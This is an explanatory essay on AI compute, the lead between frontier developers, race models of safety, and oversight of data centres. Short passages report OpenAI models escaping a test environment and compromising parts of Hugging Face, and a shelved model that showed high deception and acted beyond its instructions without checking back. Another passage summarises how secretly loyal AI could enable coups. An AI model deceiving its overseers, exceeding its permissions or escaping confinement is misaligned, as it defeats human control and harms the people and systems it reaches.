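Developers train a language model in two stages, both of which use compute. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. The pretraining loss measures its error on text it has not seen, so a lower loss is better. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as math problems and programming, and is rewarded when it succeeds.

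Pretraining loss falls predictably as compute grows. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reported that loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. By that rule, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. OpenAI used 46% more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025. If both companies had used the same methods and spent the same share of their compute on pretraining, OpenAI's loss would have been only about 2% lower than Anthropic's.

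Small differences in loss matter. Anthropic's loss on its own test data fell 24%, from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, its best public model in late 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Claude 1 was an early chatbot and Fable 5.2 can work alone for hours, although reinforcement learning accounts for some of the improvement.

Better methods also lower the loss. Researchers therefore use the term "effective compute" for the number of operations multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Doubling the efficiency raises effective compute as much as doubling the number of chips.

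A developer with a capable model stays at the frontier only if it can pay for the next one. If it has too few chips to serve its customers, it loses revenue it could have spent on research.

### How OpenAI divides its compute

Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to the final training runs that produce its released models. It used spending figures that OpenAI had shown investors and estimated the cost of the final runs. For GPT-4.5, it based the cost on the likely size of the cluster and length of the run. For the other models, it estimated the number of operations and converted that into a cost.

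| Use in 2024 | Spending | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | About $0.5 billion | 7% |
| Experiments and other research | About $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Inference for users | About $1.8 billion | 26% |

The investor figures included a forecast for the last quarter and probably leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. Epoch AI found that the split between research and inference was roughly even in 2025, as more people used ChatGPT.

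A developer can spend more on research compute overall while using less compute for its final training runs. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, even though its projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

A company that already knew which methods worked could, in principle, have trained OpenAI's 2024 models for about a tenth of what OpenAI spent on research compute, because final training runs took only 9.6% of that spending. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) looked for signs that followers need fewer experiments at two Chinese developers that had published their accounts. Final runs took 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. MiniMax's higher share fits the idea. Anthropic has also accused MiniMax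 of distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, using more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, MiniMax's falls to about 12% without its video models, and three companies are too few to show whether followers generally need fewer experiments.

### Frontier models from modest training runs

The best evidence that a developer can lead without the largest training runs comes from Anthropic. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on December 4, 2026, Kaplan wrote that Anthropic had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. AI safety laws in California and New York begin to apply at that number of operations. Outside estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high.

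The limit includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Vladimir Nesov replied that the word "most" allows for the possibility that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more.

To see how small such a run is, suppose that an Nvidia H100 achieves 30% of its peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second:

- Operations per chip per day: 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10¹⁹
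- Chip-days needed: 10²⁶ ÷ (2.6 × 10¹⁹) ≈ 3.9 million
- Chips needed for a 90-day run: 3.9 million ÷ 90 ≈ 43,000
- Cost at $2 per chip-hour: 3.9 million × 24 × $2 ≈ $190 million

Abilene has the equivalent of just over a million H100s, so this run would occupy about 4% of the site for three months. A well-funded start-up could afford it but wouldn't know how to turn 10²⁶ operations into a frontier model. Anthropic learned how through years of experiments that used far more compute.

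OpenAI's models show how much the choice of training method can matter. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 had the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of ability. The gain came from reinforcement learning, which Epoch AI assumes used between 1% and 30% as much compute as the underlying model. For GPT-4.5, one of its biggest training runs, OpenAI probably used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for three to five months. GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than the other two models but scored 137, below o1, which took less compute.

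Meta is the clearest case of a developer with plenty of chips and a weak model. At the end of 2024, its AI lab was using more compute than Anthropic or xAI. But Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released the following April, scored 132.7 on the public version of the index, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored 141.6, and xAI's Grok 3 had scored 138.7. Maverick's lack of reasoning training, which was not due to a shortage of chips, probably explains much of the gap with Claude.

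In late 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5.2 narrowly led OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on Anthropic's own index, 179.4 to 176.4. Anthropic tested its own models at their best internal settings and OpenAI's at public settings, which may explain the difference. Anthropic had also added a great deal of compute during the year, so its lead is weaker evidence than Meta's case.

### The DeepSeek shock

Investors had already faced this question in January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 set off the 17% fall in Nvidia's shares. R1 was a reasoning model with open weights, so anyone could download and run it. It scored 139.3 on Epoch AI's index, only three points below o1, which OpenAI had released five weeks earlier. DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run for V3, the model it built R1 on, cost about $5.6 million.

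DeepSeek said that the $5.6 million did not include earlier research and experiments. Final training runs are a minority of research spending at every company with usable data, so the full cost must have been several times higher. Sales of AI computing power kept growing at about the same pace as before, so any investors who expected cheaper training to reduce demand for chips were wrong.

DeepSeek then fell further behind. Its V3.2 model scored 144.6 in December 2025, slightly less than OpenAI's o3 had scored in April, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro led with 154.0. By this measure DeepSeek's lag had grown from five weeks to more than seven months, though the scores have margins of error of several points. The best open-weight model in the data, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored barely higher than V3.2. In December 2026 the best open-weight models are still Chinese and still some months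 behind the best American models.

A developer that leads by only months has limited time to earn money from each new level of capability. Epoch AI found in 2025 that open models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. OpenAI can charge high prices for a new ability only until someone else offers it almost free, so it has to keep improving its models.

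### How long a tenth of the compute takes to catch up

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. A developer therefore needs only a sixth as much compute each year to reach the same capability. If a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute, it can match the leader's present model once efficiency has improved tenfold:

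- 6ᵗ = 10, where t is the time in years
- t = ln 10 ÷ ln 6 = 2.303 ÷ 1.792 ≈ 1.3 years

The follower reaches the leader's starting level after about 15 months. But the leader can use the same better methods, so it still has ten times as much effective compute and the follower is still 15 months behind.

The lag also depends on how fast compute grows. If both developers increase their training compute fivefold a year, their effective compute grows 30-fold a year (6 × 5). A tenfold gap in effective compute then puts the follower only eight months behind, although the gap itself stays tenfold.

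| Yearly growth in effective compute | Lag with a tenth of the leader's compute | Lag with two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | 3.6 years | 8 months |
| Sixfold | 1.3 years | 3 months |
| 30-fold | 8 months | 6 weeks |

Anthropic had about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025. One good idea or one failed training run could reverse a lag of six weeks to three months. Chinese developers face a much larger shortfall, since several of them together have about as much compute as OpenAI alone was using. DeepSeek's seven-month lag is close to the table's figure for a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute when effective compute grows 30-fold.

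The lowest growth rate in the table comes from *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026). Patel and Han trained small models using the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

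Patel and Han tested only pretraining, with runs of up to 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶. Their lower rate may mean that much of the progress comes from reinforcement learning or secret methods. It may also mean that many methods work better in larger runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a design that improves efficiency by 10% in a small run and fourfold in a run 100,000 times as large. A follower with little compute would gain less from such a method than the leader, so the 1.3 years would be too short.

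The calculation also assumes that the follower learns of every improvement immediately. If the follower takes six months to copy the leader's methods, it falls another six months behind. A follower can gain ground only by finding better methods than the leader's or by adding compute faster.

### Why developers still want more

Despite Anthropic's modest training runs, Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because developers need it for experiments, reinforcement learning and synthetic data (text that models generate for training other models). OpenAI's spending fits this view, since final training runs are the smallest part of it.

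Anthropic's spending suggests that it agrees with him. According to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has grown threefold a year, compared with fourfold for Anthropic's compute spending. If the two companies' compute grew at these rates and Anthropic started with two-thirds as much as OpenAI, it would catch up in about 17 months. In an interview transcribed in Sozai's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, an Anthropic executive called compute "the lifeblood of our business". The interviewer noted that the company had at one point held daily meetings to allocate it.

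The best-documented shortages concern inference. OpenAI closed its most expensive ChatGPT plan to new subscribers, and Anthropic tightened its usage limits at busy hours. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI. These shortages are good evidence that compute limits sales, but only indirect evidence that it limits capability. Developers can use many of the same chips to serve customers or to run experiments, so a company with too few must turn away customers or delay experiments.

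Chinese developers provide more direct evidence about capability. Moonshot reportedly expects that losing overseas chips would add roughly six months to the time between its major releases. If the best effective compute grows sixfold a year, that delay would put the company behind by a factor of about 2.4. No release is yet known to have slipped because of the November restrictions, but Moonshot probably wouldn't rent chips abroad if better methods could easily replace them.

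### When AI does the research

AI systems now do a growing part of the work of improving AI, which could make compute either more or less decisive. Compute could matter more if it can substitute for researchers. Today a developer needs talented researchers as well as chips, and money cannot quickly produce more researchers. If AI agents can do the same work, a company with more chips can run more of them. Every new idea also needs testing, so when ideas become easy to produce, the chips for experiments become the main constraint.

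The opposing argument is that good researchers can save compute by choosing more promising ideas, testing them in smaller runs and finding more efficient methods. Kaplan thinks that as AI makes research more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10²⁶ operations in any single run, even if it did nothing to slow its research. If more efficient methods spread through publications, departing staff or distillation, smaller developers would benefit too.

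The main disagreement is about how far thinking can replace experiments. Suppose a developer has enough chips for 100 large experiments a month. With ten times as many AI researchers, it will have more ideas but can still run only 100 large experiments. If small tests predict the results of large ones well, the extra researchers can still speed up progress a great deal. If many methods show their value only in large runs, the developer with the most chips has a bigger advantage.

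Davidson accepts that this second possibility reduces the chance of a "software-only intelligence explosion", in which AI improves its own software at an accelerating pace without additional chips. But he considers the effect small, because companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and their compute does not grow enough in that time to inflate the result by much.

Developers are using AI for research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had achieved its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would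 take a skilled researcher a few days. Its researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but OpenAI did not expect overall progress to speed up as much, because research has other bottlenecks.

Coding agents also compete with experiments for chips. Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that OpenAI researchers' use of these agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. At that rate, use would grow 4,096-fold in a year, while OpenAI's compute has grown only about fourfold a year. Unless the growth in use slows, agents will take up a large share of the company's research compute.

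It is less clear that AI researchers have already accelerated progress. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. Gains on general tests of ability have not sped up as much. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thinks AI could help discover a burst of new training algorithms as early as 2027.

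Two posts on LessWrong offer more ordinary explanations. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of human research at once, using compute it already had. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* notes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's sped up similarly in late 2025. Anthropic may have expanded reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. Coding agents were too weak to explain OpenAI's acceleration in 2024, so they may not be needed to explain Anthropic's.

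If gw is right, OpenAI had the compute for better models for some time before it knew how to use it. That would help explain how Anthropic caught up with less compute. It would also mean OpenAI could improve quickly once it had solved the problem, because it already had the chips.

Automated research probably favors developers that have both strong models and many chips. The leaders use their best models internally before anyone else can. Anthropic's strongest internal model in November scored 186.3, almost seven points above Fable 5.2, so a rival that relies on public models does its research with a weaker model and fewer chips. Several companies have this advantage, which depends on the quality of their models as much as on the size of their data centers.

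Anthropic has proposed that developers report how they allocate compute and how much of their research is done by AI. If several developers published these figures along with their yearly efficiency gains, outsiders could see whether those with more compute for experiments improve their methods faster.

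## Would fewer frontier developers be safer?

If there were fewer frontier developers, each would probably feel less pressure to cut corners, but fewer organizations would control powerful AI. The safety gain would be small if the two best developers remained close in capability, because each would still fear falling behind the other. So far Stargate has not given OpenAI a secure lead.

People concerned with AI safety worry that competition leaves too little time to make models safe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race to build AI far more capable than people would divert time and money from safety research, encourage secrecy and make cooperation harder.

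The number of developers matters partly because the least careful one can lower everyone's standards. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported, OpenAI wrote in its safety framework that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI has since begun rewriting the framework. If each rival independently had a 10% chance of releasing such a system in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be 19% with two rivals (1 − 0.9²) and 41% with five.

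### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled a race in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI and only one can win. The model has five variables:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and µ.
- µ is the importance of capability compared with risk-taking. At µ = 1, abandoning all precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest capability to the highest. At µ = 5 it helps only a fifth as much.
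- s is the safety level a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is enmity, from 0 (a team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI then works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to the team. But it has a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

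- s × e ÷ µ = 1 ÷ n, so s = µ ÷ (e × n)
- With µ = 1, e = 1 and two teams, s = 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%
- With five teams, s = 0.2 and the risk is 80%

Each extra team makes any one team less likely to win the race, so each has less reason to worry about how safe its own AI would be.

More teams do not always raise the risk. The paper's formulas give these probabilities of disaster when enmity is 0.5:

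| What each team knows | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 5, two teams | µ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

If nobody knows any team's capability, extra teams add no risk as long as µ is at least e × n, because a team then gains too little from cutting safety to make it worthwhile. If teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, extra teams reduce the risk, because only weak teams cut safety and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

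Frontier developers most closely resemble the teams in the last row of the table, where five teams are always more dangerous than two. Developers can test each other's public models, and several publish benchmark scores, though they keep their newest models private for a time.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models how fast developers move rather than how many precautions they take. In the model, each developer gets the full benefit of moving faster but counts only its share of the added danger, which is a third with three developers and a fifth with five. Adding developers therefore makes each one move faster, provided the industry's total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on how many developers there are.

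In Gan's main example, three racing developers take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A shared rule on research would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 4.1%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the direction of the result is more informative than its size.

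### Does the model fit Stargate?

The assumption of a single winner has not fit the industry well so far. Anthropic's annualized revenue passed $30 billion while OpenAI probably still had more compute, so a developer can do very well without leading in everything. In the model, this would have the same effect as lower enmity, making everyone safer. The assumption would fit better if AI began to improve itself so fast that no one could ever catch the leader.

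Armstrong and colleagues also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. A developer in fourth place can cause an accident too, so their model leaves out one reason to prefer fewer developers. By August 2026 every major AI developer had reported recent cyber incidents, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In July, for example, OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

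In the model, the number of teams is fixed and their capability is determined by chance. In reality, developers buy much of their capability, and high costs can drive some of them out. If Stargate widened the capability gap between developers, the effect would resemble a higher µ, because cutting safety would rarely be enough to overtake a stronger rival. If rivals matched OpenAI's spending, capabilities would stay close and cutting safety would remain tempting.

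The model also has no customers or regulators to punish unsafe conduct. *To regulate or not* (2019) adds a penalty to a similar race, in which developers that ignore safety move faster but may suffer a disaster of their own and lose all their gains. Real developers face some penalties of this kind. In August 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders warned AI companies that the Senate might act if they did not slow down, and OpenAI announced a slowdown just over a week later, according to TechSpot. Several of its senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would leave without a pause.

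Having fewer American developers would not end competition with China. "We can't pause," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). Even a single national project might race. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats how hard such a project would race as a key question, because it affects whether the project would notice danger. Chinese developers are some months behind and short of chips, so a merged American project could slow down a little without losing its lead, but Bessent's comment suggests that the government might not let it.

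### Distant rivals and close ones

When everyone's capability is known, the leader's safety level in the model is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity of 0.5:

- A lead of 0.1 gives a safety level of 0.2 and an 80% risk of disaster.
- A lead of 0.4 gives a safety level of 0.8 and a 20% risk.
- A lead of 0.5 or more gives complete safety.

A commitment as large and public as Stargate could reduce the danger or increase it. A start-up that would need tens of billions of dollars to catch up may decide not to try, which is the aim of preemption. A close competitor has more reason to respond, since one good model or one large contract to rent compute could put it ahead. If it adds compute, the leader's advantage shrinks and both have more reason to cut back on safety.

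OpenAI and Anthropic are in a close race. Anthropic's best public model slightly outscored OpenAI's in late 2026, and forecasts had Anthropic matching OpenAI's power capacity by the end of the year. Stargate is more likely to discourage the weakest developers, but in this version of the race model their departure would not affect the leader's safety level, which depends only on the team in second place.

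A large lead might also make the developers who are behind more reckless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) linked unsafe choices to a player's position in the race and the opponent's behavior. Those analyses were unplanned, and the race was short and simple, so the evidence is only suggestive. But if the result holds for companies, a secure lead would make OpenAI safer and its rivals more dangerous.

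### Power in few hands

A narrow field could be dangerous even if every model worked exactly as its developer intended. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) explain how advanced AI could help a small group seize control of a country. A coup normally needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse. The authors describe three ways around this:

- Political or military leaders could replace people with AI systems that are loyal to them personally.
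- Insiders at a developer could give its models secret loyalties, which would remain hidden after governments and armies adopted them.
- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or designing weapons.

OpenAI depends on Oracle and SB Energy for its buildings, on banks and investors for money, and in Ohio on the government for electricity. These partners could refuse to support a plan they knew about, and OpenAI could not quickly replace them. But landlords and lenders probably wouldn't notice a model's secret loyalty. A landlord can see how much electricity a building uses without knowing what the models in it are doing, and lenders mainly check whether a borrower can pay.

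In November 2026 OpenAI began letting four outside organizations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI could presumably end the arrangement, so it is a weaker check than an inspection required by law.

Exclusive access is the mechanism most closely tied to the number of developers. As long as Anthropic and OpenAI have similar models, neither company's insiders have a capability that nobody else can match. If one were no longer at the frontier, the other's unreleased models could be well ahead of any that outsiders could use for defense. Davidson and his coauthors recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, which is possible only if several exist.

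Dependence on the government worsens the danger of personally loyal AI. An administration that controls a developer's power supply, or owns part of the company, could demand models that obey it without the usual limits. Bans give it further leverage. The Pentagon affirmed one on Anthropic's Mythos model in September 2026, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Having several developers is only a partial defense, since officials can take their business to the most compliant one, but it does let researchers who refuse to build a personally loyal model move to a competitor.

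OpenAI itself argues against having only a few frontier developers. In its *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his coauthors wrote that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". They also want all frontier developers to accept shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. The two positions are compatible, because a rule that binds every developer can slow the race without reducing the number of competitors. In Gan's model, one developer's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly.

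No such rule exists yet. On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan notes that the accord has no penalties and sets no limit on speed.

### Do fixed payments force early releases?

A developer with large fixed payments has a reason to release a model as soon as customers will pay for it. Once OpenAI's Oracle contract reaches its average rate, it will cost about $5 billion a month, more than the $4.2 billion or so OpenAI now earns. OpenAI must make the payments whether or not a new model is ready. The incentive would be strongest if OpenAI were close to bankruptcy, because its shareholders would have little left to lose from a risky release, while creditors and the public would bear much of the harm if it went wrong.

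OpenAI is not in that position. Its plans require revenue to grow by about 5% a month. Suppose that delaying a model stopped all growth for one month, after which growth resumed at the same rate. Revenue over the following year would be lower by:

- $4.17 billion × (1.05¹² − 1) ≈ $3.3 billion

This is about 2.5% of the $130 billion OpenAI reportedly had on its balance sheet. The company can afford a delay of a month or two, though investors might react badly.

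OpenAI had to make such a choice in September 2026. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). On September 28 it confirmed that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model showed high levels of deception and did more than it was asked without checking back.

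The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 is good evidence that financial pressure does not always determine what a developer releases. The model was supposed to be much better at working without human help, an ability that businesses pay for. OpenAI's annualized revenue then stayed flat for two months, so shelving the model may have cost the company money, although the poor reception of its successor, GPT-6.2, also contributed to the flat revenue.

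But the decision was easier because OpenAI still had new products to sell, and its payments to Oracle under the $300 billion contract were not due to begin until 2027. The company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two other new models the week before, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

OpenAI's earlier slowdown is more mixed evidence. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". Sixteen days later it released GPT-6 Astra, which it rated a critical cybersecurity risk, at first only to businesses so that they could fix their vulnerabilities. Semafor described OpenAI as trying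 to regain the initiative from Anthropic, which suggests that competition was at least as strong a pressure as debt.

Anthropic also has very large minimum payments to its cloud suppliers, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic did not pause when OpenAI did in August, but at the end of November it said it was delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and alignment (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Both leading developers have therefore accepted delays of weeks despite their obligations. Neither has yet had to choose between a long delay and being able to make a payment.

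More compute can also make safety measures easier to run. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. Monitoring a gigawatt of inference would therefore take roughly 200 megawatts, about as much as Abilene had running at the end of 2025. A developer that is short of chips has to take capacity for monitoring away from customers or research.

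### Are a few large sites easier to oversee?

Large data centers are hard to hide. Epoch AI can follow construction at Abilene from satellite images and permits, and an inspector could count the racks. Five companies owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a regulator could learn a lot by requiring reports from a few owners. Cloud operators such as Oracle also know how many chips each customer rents. This kind of monitoring doesn't require a small number of developers, because many developers can rent from the same few owners.

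Knowing where the chips are does not reveal how a developer is using them. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, enough for some of Anthropic's frontier models in 2026, needs about 43,000 H100s for 90 days. That is about a third of the compute in one of Abilene's eight buildings, and the run would look much like ordinary inference from outside. Inspectors would need the operator's records or access to the developer's systems to tell the difference.

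Oversight of large sites also becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency keeps rising sixfold a year, a developer could match the same model with about 1,200 H100s two years later, few enough to fit in an ordinary data center.
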